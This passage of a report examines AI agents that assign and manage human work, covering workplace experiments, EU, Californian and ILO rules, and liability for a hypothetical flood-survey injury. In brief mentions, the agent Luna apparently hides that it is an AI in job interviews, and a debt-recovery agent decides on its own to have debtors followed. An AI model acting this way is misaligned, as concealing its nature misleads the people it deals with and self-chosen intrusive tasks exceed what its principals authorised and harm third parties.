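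Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, though they test much simpler forms of management. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received their lists of goods to collect from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the rest received theirs from a person. Both groups' lists followed the same rule, so only the apparent source differed. The workers assigned to the machine rated their assignments as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked goods roughly 16% to 18% more efficiently. A second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results.

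People don't necessarily resent a machine that hands out work, and they may trust it more than a supervisor who could have favourites. But the warehouse machine only distributed lists, and it never ordered the wrong goods or lost the rota.

People react worse when a machine watches and judges them than when a person does. In two experiments with 157 and 117 participants, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceived autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked people to come up with ideas while either a person or an AI supposedly monitored them. Those who believed an AI was watching criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist when the AI monitored them to help them improve than when it monitored them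 to evaluate them.

These studies used short tasks or imagined jobs, so they are weak evidence about months of real employment. They suggest that Luna's rota and its cameras should be judged separately, since workers may accept an agent that assigns shifts but object to one that writes new rules after watching them on video. A flood office could apply the same distinction by using residents' location data to warn them about rising water while keeping that data out of any record of how well they worked.

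## What the law requires when software assigns work to people

Luna, an AI agent, interviewed Andon Market's staff and sets their shifts, but it can't be their employer because no legal system treats an AI agent as a person. Someone else has to be the legal party to any contract it makes. JURIST names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the marketplace.

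The account owner will usually be the best candidate for the employer, because it set the agent's goal and pays the bill. RentAHuman's terms support this, since they make the client behind an agent responsible for what the agent does. At Andon Market, Andon Labs is the formal employer. A marketplace worker who is owed $15 cannot sue an account called "Claude" and may struggle to find out which client is behind it.

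### Employee or contractor

Whether the client is also an employer depends mainly on what happens during the work, whatever the contract calls the relationship. Countries give different weight to three tests. *Control* is who decides when, where and how someone works, and what happens if they refuse. *Dependence* is how much the person relies on one client for a living. *Integration* is whether the work is part of the client's main business.

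| Test | Marketplace worker who takes one photograph | Attendant at Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Client fixes the place and the proof, but the worker can ignore the posting | Luna fixes shifts and rules, and watches by camera |
| Dependence | Very little, with so few jobs on offer | Regular pay from one company |
| Integration | Weak for a city, strong for a company that sells street data | Strong, since attendants serve the customers |
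| Likely status | Contractor | Employee |

JURIST argues that exact instructions from an algorithm strengthen the case that a worker is an employee, because they leave the worker no room for judgement. This is only partly convincing, since a client can order a passport photograph in an exact size without employing the photographer. There would be better evidence of control if the agent decided when the person worked, tracked their movements and offered them less work after they refused a task.

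Courts have disagreed even about well-studied cases. According to JURIST, the UK Supreme Court found in 2021 that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's top court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app. A deployer that changes how its agent treats refusals could likewise change the legal status of everyone the agent hires.

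### Whom the Platform Work Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the company has its seat. It defines a digital labour platform as a person or company whose service meets four conditions:

- The company provides it at least partly at a distance, for example through a website or app.
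- A customer requests it.
- Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of it.
- It uses automated systems to monitor those individuals, or to make or support important decisions about them.

These conditions fit a contractor that runs a paid flood survey for a city through an app. They probably don't fit the Stockholm café, because it serves its coffee over a counter. In that case the directive wouldn't cover the baristas, even though an AI agent manages them, but it does cover a courier whose app uses a much simpler program. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the directive may cover many companies outside the gig economy.

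The directive does not cover websites that only display offers and requests, or organisations that coordinate volunteers. A resident who surveys the flood without pay therefore gains no rights under the directive, even though the planner may send volunteers and paid workers down the same streets.

For paid workers, the directive creates a *presumption of employment*. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The platform bears the burden of proof because it has the algorithms and records. Direct orders, pressure and penalties can all count as control. But governments don't have to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases, and it covers only the period from 2 December 2026 onward.

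The presumption concerns the relationship between the worker and the platform, so on a marketplace the presumed employer would be the marketplace, not the client whose agent chose the worker.

### What platforms must explain, and what a person must decide

By the first working day, a platform must tell each person in writing about its automated systems, including what they monitor and which decisions they make or support. It must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance. For the flood survey, the platform would have to tell residents how the planner weighs evenness against quantity (the α in its coverage formula) and how much their past jobs affect their chance of selection. Job applicants must receive the same kind of information before selection starts.

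Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms them as much. Software may make the other decisions, such as who goes to which street. The platform must have enough trained people to oversee the software, and they must have the authority to override it and be protected from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. This oversight depends on people noticing bad decisions, and the experiments on plan approval give some reason to doubt that they will.

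People can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a human contact. For some decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the person asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. It must correct a decision that violated the person's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

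These rights would help the worker whose genuine photograph an agent rejects, but they apply only after the agent has refused to pay. The directive doesn't list a refusal to pay among the decisions a person must make, so an agent can probably still make it alone.

Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, and must not monitor their conversations. Zhu and colleagues wanted such a channel in conversational crowdsensing. A deployer that counts as a platform couldn't remove the channel, even if it had workers complete their tasks independently.

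Some of the directive's rights depend on employment status.

| Right | Employee | Self-employed person |
|---|---|---|
| Information about automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on a suspension | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review | Yes | Yes, except for some who sell services to consumers |
| No tracking outside work | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of the software's safety risks | Yes | No |
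| Consultation of representatives before a new system | Yes | No |

The gap in safety rights between employees and self-employed people matters most in a flood. A platform must assess whether its software could cause accidents among its employees, and it must not use the software to put undue pressure on them. A self-employed resident can find out why the planner chose the harbour, but has no right under this directive to an assessment of the danger there.

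### Four countries met the deadline

A directive obliges governments to change their national law, and workers generally can't use it against a private company until their government has done so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which relays a count by the news site EUobserver. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted three, leaving out Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

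Workers elsewhere have some protection. According to 444, Malta and Cyprus already give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden comply with parts of the directive. Spain has had a presumption of employment since 2021 and Belgium since 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. EU data protection law also gives people across the EU a right to human intervention when a company uses software alone to make a significant decision about them.

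National versions will differ. Poland's proposed version would let labour inspectors start a reclassification themselves and extend the presumption to intermediaries. But Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute fears the Czech government will use the new law to weaken protections in other sectors.

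The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in putting a directive into national law. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers.

### The AI Act's later start

The EU's AI Act can cover the baristas whom the directive probably misses, because it applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to select job applicants, monitor and evaluate workers, or decide on promotion and dismissal. The high-risk category also includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

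The company that develops a system for assigning work to people must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor how the system performs and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

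These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the postponed uses. A type of system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Mona has managed the café since April 2026, so Andon Labs might benefit from this exemption. But the company plans to switch to stronger models, and a new language model may well count as a significant change. Under the 2024 text, systems for public authorities, such as a city's flood planner, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

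Two other rules already apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since February 2025 the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, with limited exceptions. Since 2 August 2026 it has also required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Luna did not always reveal in its interviews that it was an AI, which would probably break the second rule in the EU today.

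Whether a sensing planner counts as high-risk depends on the data it uses. MAPUS matches people with routes partly by their habits and finances, and the AI strategist in conversational crowdsensing uses people's ability and reputation. Both fit the description well. A planner that uses only a resident's current position and hours of availability is harder to classify. Its deployer would argue that a position is neither behaviour nor a trait, while a resident might reply that a series of positions over time is a precise record of behaviour.

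### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a broad bill on software that manages workers in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) lists the veto as sustained in March 2026, so the bill is not law. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill would have covered contractors and applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments. Employers would generally have had to give notice before using the software.

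Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that before it passed, lawmakers replaced "worker" with "employee", removed the blocking of workers' accounts from the decisions it covers, and dropped a clause that would have let workers sue. Before the signing, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States.

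The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result. An employer may not use a result that this person can't confirm or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, so an employer that skipped these steps in 20 dismissals might owe $10,000.

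TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence, but the statute also accepts the data behind the system's output. The difference matters in Luna's dismissal case, where a reviewer could have checked Luna's advice against Luna's own records, which missed most of the employee's late arrivals.

Andon Labs might not have needed a reviewer. It could have argued that it didn't rely primarily on Luna, since its own researcher supplied the earlier warnings that changed Luna's recommendation. The statute doesn't define "primarily", but once someone shows in a dispute that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

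From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 1883, will ban AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions. Luna could still use its cameras to see who is on the phone.

### A treaty that starts in 2027 at the earliest

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The Straits Times' *World’s first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation* reports that the convention binds a country 12 months after that country ratifies it, provided that two countries have ratified it. It therefore can't bind any country before June 2027.

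Unlike the EU directive, the convention gives self-employed people a right to a safe and healthy working environment. It also covers anyone who "organizes and/or facilitates" paid work at a customer's request, as quoted in National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), which could include a marketplace that the directive treats as a noticeboard. But the convention has no presumption of employment, and countries may exclude some categories of workers if they justify it.

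Sources disagree about whether the ILO's global standard on platform work requires minimum wages for all platform workers. National Law Review reports that it does, whereas Human Rights Watch says it firmly requires them only for employees and requires governments to consider them for others. Human Rights Watch is probably right, because the ILO's own summary, quoted in Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*, mentions only encouragement to extend adequate pay to people outside an employment relationship.

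The United States voted against the convention and is unlikely to ratify it, so for now it offers little to the people who work for Luna.

### One errand and twelve assignments

Suppose the flood office's agent posts a single errand, a photograph for €15, on a marketplace similar to RentAHuman. The worker lives in Italy, where the directive has become national law. The first dispute would be whether the marketplace is a platform or a noticeboard. Under the directive, a platform must play a significant role in matching people with tasks. RentAHuman's search tools, escrow and dispute service go beyond what a noticeboard offers, but the client's agent chooses the worker. If a court still found that the marketplace was a platform, the worker could demand to know why a photograph was rejected. The worker would have difficulty proving they were an employee, because they were free to ignore the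 posting.

If the agent instead finds the worker through a directory and phones them, as Luna did with its painters, there may be no platform, because arranging a single errand hardly makes the flood office one.

In the second case, a contractor pays a resident to carry a sensor for two hours, and its planner changes the route every ten minutes, for a total of 12 assignments. The planner sets the resident's route and tracks each step, so the evidence of control is strong. It would be stronger if refusing assignments reduced the resident's future work. The contractor also appears to meet all four conditions for a platform. A city that ran the survey itself might meet them too, because the directive's preamble allows a platform to be its own customer.

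The resident could ask for the reasons behind any of the 12 assignments. But none of these laws requires a person to approve an assignment before the planner sends it, although a person must make the decision before the contractor can remove the resident from the app. As an employee, the resident would also have the protection of the directive's safety rules and general workplace safety law.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | One paid errand | Paid route, changed every ten minutes |
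|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | National law in four states by the deadline | Disputed | Probably applies |
| AI Act: notice that one is dealing with an AI | Applies | Applies if the agent messages the worker | Applies if the planner messages the resident |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Likely if the agent ranks candidates | Depends on the data the planner uses |
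| California's SB 947 | From 1 July 2027 | Does not apply to contractors | Applies only to discipline or dismissal of employees |
| California's SB 7 | Vetoed | None | None |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | June 2027 at the earliest | Probably covered in states that ratify | Probably covered in states that ratify |

In the second case, if the planner stops offering routes to an employee who refused the harbour, California's law leaves open whether this is scheduling, as the employer could claim, or discipline, as the employee could. The vetoed bill would have avoided this dispute because it also covered job assignments.

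### Cost and delay

Employers object above all to cost and uncertainty. Lawyers quoted in Mondaq's article on the directive fear a wave of claims from people who say a company wrongly treated them as self-employed. Each government can set many of the criteria itself, so a company that works in several countries could face a different test in each. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. The head of the International Organisation of Employers, however, praised the ILO convention for letting each country determine employment status by its own criteria, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*.

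EU lawmakers accepted a similar argument for the AI Act. They explained in the amending regulation that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the 2026 date risked increasing costs significantly.

The objection that human review slows the work is weaker. If 40 residents get 12 assignments each, there are 480 in all. If residents question 5% of them and each explanation takes 5 minutes, the contractor needs two hours of staff time. Most explanations can wait until the survey is over. Suspensions cause more delay, because an agent that detects a series of fake photographs at night can't block the sender until a person has decided, though it can still keep the suspect readings off the map.

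Trade unions reply that every postponement harms workers. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that as companies use more AI, more workers come under intrusive algorithmic management, and that governments that are late are denying millions of people their basic rights. Europinione also cites a November report by the EU agency Eurofound, in which more than 40% of platform workers reported problems such as intrusive surveillance and little autonomy. In a German study cited by Human Rights Watch, delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. The accident figures show that the work is dangerous, but they don't measure how much of the danger comes from the software.

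SB 947 came from California's union federation, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026). The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, welcomed the final version as a way to ensure human oversight, although amendments had excluded the gig workers whom apps can cut off without a hearing.

Delay is easier to justify for the AI Act than for the directive, because companies can't easily follow technical standards that don't exist yet. The directive mostly requires platforms to disclose rules they already use and to put a person in charge of suspensions. Four governments wrote those requirements into law within the two years allowed.

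## Who answers when an assigned task causes harm

If an assigned task injures someone, one party may deserve the blame while another owes compensation, as a hypothetical case shows.

### An injury in Mill Lane

Suppose a contractor runs the flood survey for a city's emergency office. It built the planner around a language model rented from a developer and hires residents through an online marketplace. At 14:02 the planner proposes a plan of 40 tasks. One would pay a resident called Marta €15 to photograph the rising water at a street sign in Mill Lane. The operator, a contractor employee, approves the plan after eight seconds.

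At 14:09 a drone reports that the current in Mill Lane has become much faster. The planner updates its depth map but doesn't pass the warning to the operator or Marta. At 14:15 she steps off the kerb to fit the whole sign in the picture. The water knocks her over and she breaks her hip.

| Participant | Knew | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency office (requester) | Residents would work near floodwater | The deadline, or the rules on where people may go |
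| Contractor (deployer) | In a test, the planner failed to pass on 2 of 50 drone warnings | The software, or the launch date |
| Model developer | Its model can overlook a message in a long input | The model, or the advice to customers |
| Marketplace | The place and the price | Its form for postings, by requiring a hazard notice |
| Operator | The map and the coverage score, but not the speed of the water | The plan, by rejecting it |
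| Marta (worker) | The water looked shallow, and only a photograph would earn the €15 | Her own position, by staying on the pavement |

Only the planner had received both the drone's report and Marta's location, and a planner can't answer for anything.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. People who use a machine as its manual describes can predict what it will do, so they answer for the result. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers for the result.

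A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each type of ground was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. The rover might then drive into a hole without the operator commanding it to, and the programmer could reply that it learned about the ground on Mars.

Part of this argument applies to Mill Lane. Nobody told the planner to treat a faster current as a mapping matter, and nobody could have predicted that it would do so at 14:09. But the contractor could predict that the planner would lose some warnings. If it loses 4% of them, as in the test, it has a 56% chance of losing at least one in an afternoon with 20 warnings.

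Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, finds a similar gap when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The programmers aren't responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might choose wrong targets, or if it has learned to choose in ways they couldn't predict. The commander accepts some risk, as with artillery shells that may land off target, but the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. The weapon can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because somebody must be able to answer for each death.

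Sparrow also doubts that human approval fully solves the problem. A fighter pilot who fires because an AI system labelled an aircraft as hostile still relies on a decision that somebody else must answer for. The Mill Lane operator, who relied on the planner's map, is in a similar position.

The best reply to the claim that no one is responsible is that someone chose to deploy the system. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. They say that either no one is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. People can also be blamed for earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is still responsible for choosing to drink.

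This reply works for Mill Lane because the contractor knew about the lost warnings and launched the planner anyway. It would be weaker if 10,000 tests had gone perfectly, because then perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Someone could still owe Marta money, though, since the law doesn't always require fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his responsibility gap look wider than it is.

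### Blame for the person nearest the machine

The operator may get the blame even when the contractor deserves most of it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such an operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they misjudged the level.

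In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

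Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

The Mill Lane operator resembles those technicians in one respect, because nothing on the screen showed the current. But the operator approved 40 tasks in eight seconds, a fifth of a second per task. Whether that was careless depends largely on how much time the contractor allowed and whether a longer look would have revealed anything. Automation bias would also have made a quick approval more likely.

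*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer systems. If a medical chatbot recommends drugs that are dangerous together, the nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame. These examples show that the wrong person can be blamed, but a few notorious accidents can't show how often this happens.

### When everyone did a part

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called a related difficulty the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Blaming only the person at the top can be unfair, and blaming the whole organisation treats careful and careless members alike.

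In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) uses two tests to decide whether an individual is responsible. The person's act or omission must have helped cause the harm, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Almost everyone in the Mill Lane table passes the first test, so responsibility depends mainly on the second.

The operator might say that any colleague would have approved the plan too. Thompson rejects this excuse because each colleague could use it in turn, until nobody was responsible. A manager at the contractor might claim not to have known what happened at 14:09. That excuse fails too, because it is enough that managers knew mistakes of this kind were probable. The marketplace can more plausibly claim it didn't know, at least until other workers report dangerous flood tasks.

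Thompson would also make specific people responsible for finding and correcting faults in the organisation's design. They need independence and enough knowledge to see patterns. For the flood survey, such a person could check after each job whether every warning had arrived. They would need the power to delay the next survey, or they too would be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what would have kept people in control before an accident. A person who is present and can press a button may still lack the information or options to control anything, so the paper sets two conditions for human control.

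Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The office wanted a photograph only if Marta could take it safely. The planner received a report that she couldn't but left the task in place, so it failed this condition.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineer who ran the test assumed that operators would catch any lost warnings, while the operator accepted responsibility for the plan but had never heard of the test. Nobody then had both parts of the necessary understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap in such cases.

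Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would presumably reply that the blame lies with whoever let one person know about the failures while another expected to answer for them. That seems right for a contractor that could have told its operators about the test in one email. The tracing condition is still useful because a deployer can check it before launch by asking who in the company could both explain the planner's known failures and expect to answer for them.

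### What happens when a company calls its AI an employee

The contractor's wording could also affect how carefully its staff check the planner. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

In the experiment that followed, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Managers in the same field got the same documents. The researchers told about a third of the managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another third that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

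The label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome across the whole sample, but it did have an effect among managers whose employers already put AI agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, out of 100 | 44 | −7 |
| Requested another review, at a cost if it was unnecessary | 50% | +22 points |
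| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

These managers checked less well and more often asked for someone else to check. The evidence is only suggestive, since the subgroup probably had fewer than 200 people across the three labels. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by company size, industry or use of AI, which makes some other explanations less likely.

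Summaries have made the result sound more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. The original paper's figure is 16%, and it applies only to that subgroup.

According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one manager's organisation has an agent named Kevin, and when something goes wrong people ask why Kevin made a mistake. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Wiles recommends having a person own every agent and answer for its errors. At Mill Lane, "the planner missed it" would accurately describe the event but would not give Marta an answer.

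### How Marta could get compensation

The details vary by country, but Marta has several possible routes.

| Route | What she has to show | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her care, failed to take it and so caused the injury | That person or company |
| Employer's liability for staff | The operator was negligent at work | The contractor |
| Workers' compensation | She was a covered worker, injured at work | The employer's insurer or a public fund |
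| Product liability | A defect in the software caused the injury | The manufacturer |

*Negligence* means a failure to take reasonable care. Under one test, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a lost warning injures someone in 1 of every 500 surveys, at an average cost of €200,000. The expected loss is €400 per survey, or €8,000 a year for a contractor that runs 20. If a program that forwards every drone warning to nearby workers costs €3,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent by this test. Courts don't usually calculate this so literally, but the contractor's own test result would be damaging evidence in most of them.

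Marta doesn't need to collect from the operator personally, because an employer generally pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. She can therefore be compensated even if the operator has no savings, and the operator is partly protected from taking the legal blame for the system's failures. The rule covers people's negligence, so it doesn't automatically extend to a software planner's mistakes. For those, she would argue that the contractor itself was careless in testing or using the software.

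*Workers' compensation* pays medical costs and part of lost wages without proof of fault. In return, employees in most US states can't sue their employer for negligence, though they can still sue others, such as a software developer. Independent contractors usually fall outside these schemes, so Marta's employment status could matter more to her than whether anyone was careless. Only some places cover volunteers.

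Agency law helps connect the planner's messages to the contractor. A legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind them to a contract. An AI agent doesn't qualify, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so those people are often bound as a principal would be.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. If the planner had told Marta that the spot was safe, the contractor would have trouble denying responsibility for the message. Bhatt's view that liability should follow the agent's request would go further by making the request the starting point for deciding who is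 liable.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Marta could bring a claim even though she never bought the planner.

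The claimant would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A flood-planning system that drops warnings about fast water probably meets that definition. A court may also consider how a system learns after its release.

The contractor could be both deployer and manufacturer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The model developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Proving the model was defective would be harder, since the contractor decided how the planner passed on warnings. The marketplace matched Marta with a job but didn't supply the planner, so the directive probably wouldn't apply to it.

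The most useful change for someone in Marta's position concerns evidence. Once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

If the contractor put its planner into service last spring, the 1985 directive still applies, and it leaves room to dispute whether software is a product. A substantial later modification might bring the planner under the new rules, so a contractor that keeps replacing its language model could end up arguing over which update counted as substantial.

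### Why the planner can't pay or go to prison

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, hold insurance or be a defendant in court. The deployer would pay any fine imposed on the agent.

No one can punish the planner in the ordinary sense either. Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, restricting its movements or destroying it wouldn't be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Switching off the planner may prevent another accident, but it doesn't hold the planner accountable for the harm already done.

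Companies can't suffer either, yet the law fines them and makes them pay damages. This works because they hold assets and the people inside them respond to the loss. A legislature could in principle give AI agents a similar status and a fund of their own. The danger is that a deployer would put only €10,000 in the fund and tell Marta to sue the agent instead of the deployer.

Something close to this may be possible without new legislation. According to JURIST, in 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its workers with machines, left its decisions to computers and bought back its own shares. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented it. An injured worker could sue such a company but could recover no more than the company owned, so compulsory insurance would matter more than whether a person ran it.

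### An errand with a hidden purpose

Marta knew what her photograph was for, but the workers in a case that JURIST describes do not. Someone tells an AI agent to find out everything about a particular person's routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car is parked outside a third address at night. A stalker can combine their answers to work out where to find the victim.

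Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A worker who honestly believes that the photograph is for a property survey has none of these. But many legal systems treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. This might apply to a worker who took the job without asking why the posting said "make sure she doesn't see you".

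The person who gave the instruction is easier to convict. Under criminal law, someone who uses an unsuspecting person to commit a crime has long counted as the offender, and using software to recruit that person shouldn't change this. But the instruction can be hard to find, since it may exist only in the agent's logs.

JURIST describes a newer problem, in which nobody intended a crime. Suppose a company tells its agent to recover unpaid debts, and the agent decides to have the debtors followed. The company never wrote or read that task. JURIST argues that earlier tools did not routinely generate instructions their operators couldn't foresee.

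That is a real obstacle to convicting the company of a crime that requires intent, but a smaller one to a civil claim. Negligence doesn't generally require a company to foresee the exact errand, only that kind of harm, and a company that gives an agent a broad goal, a budget and access to hired workers should expect some intrusive tasks. If it had already seen such tasks and kept going, a prosecutor might also argue recklessness. The same reasoning would apply to the Mill Lane contractor if Marta had died, because its managers knew that warnings went missing.

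### The records that would settle the case

Most of the disputes about Mill Lane are disputes about facts that software could have recorded.

| Question | Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The office's request and the contractor's settings | The office shares the blame if it insisted on photographs from inside the flooded area |
| Which version did the operator approve? | The exact plan, with the time and any later edits | The operator didn't approve a task that the planner added afterwards |
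| What did the operator see? | A copy of the screen and the time spent on it | A missing hazard notice shifts blame to whoever designed the screen |
| Who could stop the task? | The list of permissions in force at 14:09 | Someone who saw the danger but had no stop button isn't to blame for failing to press it |
| Who received the warning? | Delivery records for the drone's message | If the message reached Marta's phone, her own share of the fault grows |

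*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, likewise recommends logs that show both what an operator could see and what they decided. Without a record of what was on the screen, a logged approval looks like informed consent to everything in the plan.

If investigators ask a language-model planner the next day why it didn't pass on a warning, it will write a plausible answer that may have nothing to do with the cause. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) therefore argues that investigators should rely only on records that the surrounding software made at the time of the events.

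The contractor also has to keep the records long enough for an injured person to use them in a claim. The AI Act's future six-month minimum for logs is much shorter than the three years that the new product liability rules generally allow for bringing one. A contractor that deleted its logs after seven months could comply with the AI Act and still leave Marta without her best evidence. It should at least preserve everything connected with a reported injury.

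### Strict liability or shared fault

Legislators could make deployers *strictly liable*, so that they pay for injuries caused by the tasks their planner assigns, even if they were careful. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* favours strict liability because it stops companies from using an agent's supposed autonomy to avoid responsibility. Under shared fault, each participant instead pays according to its own carelessness.

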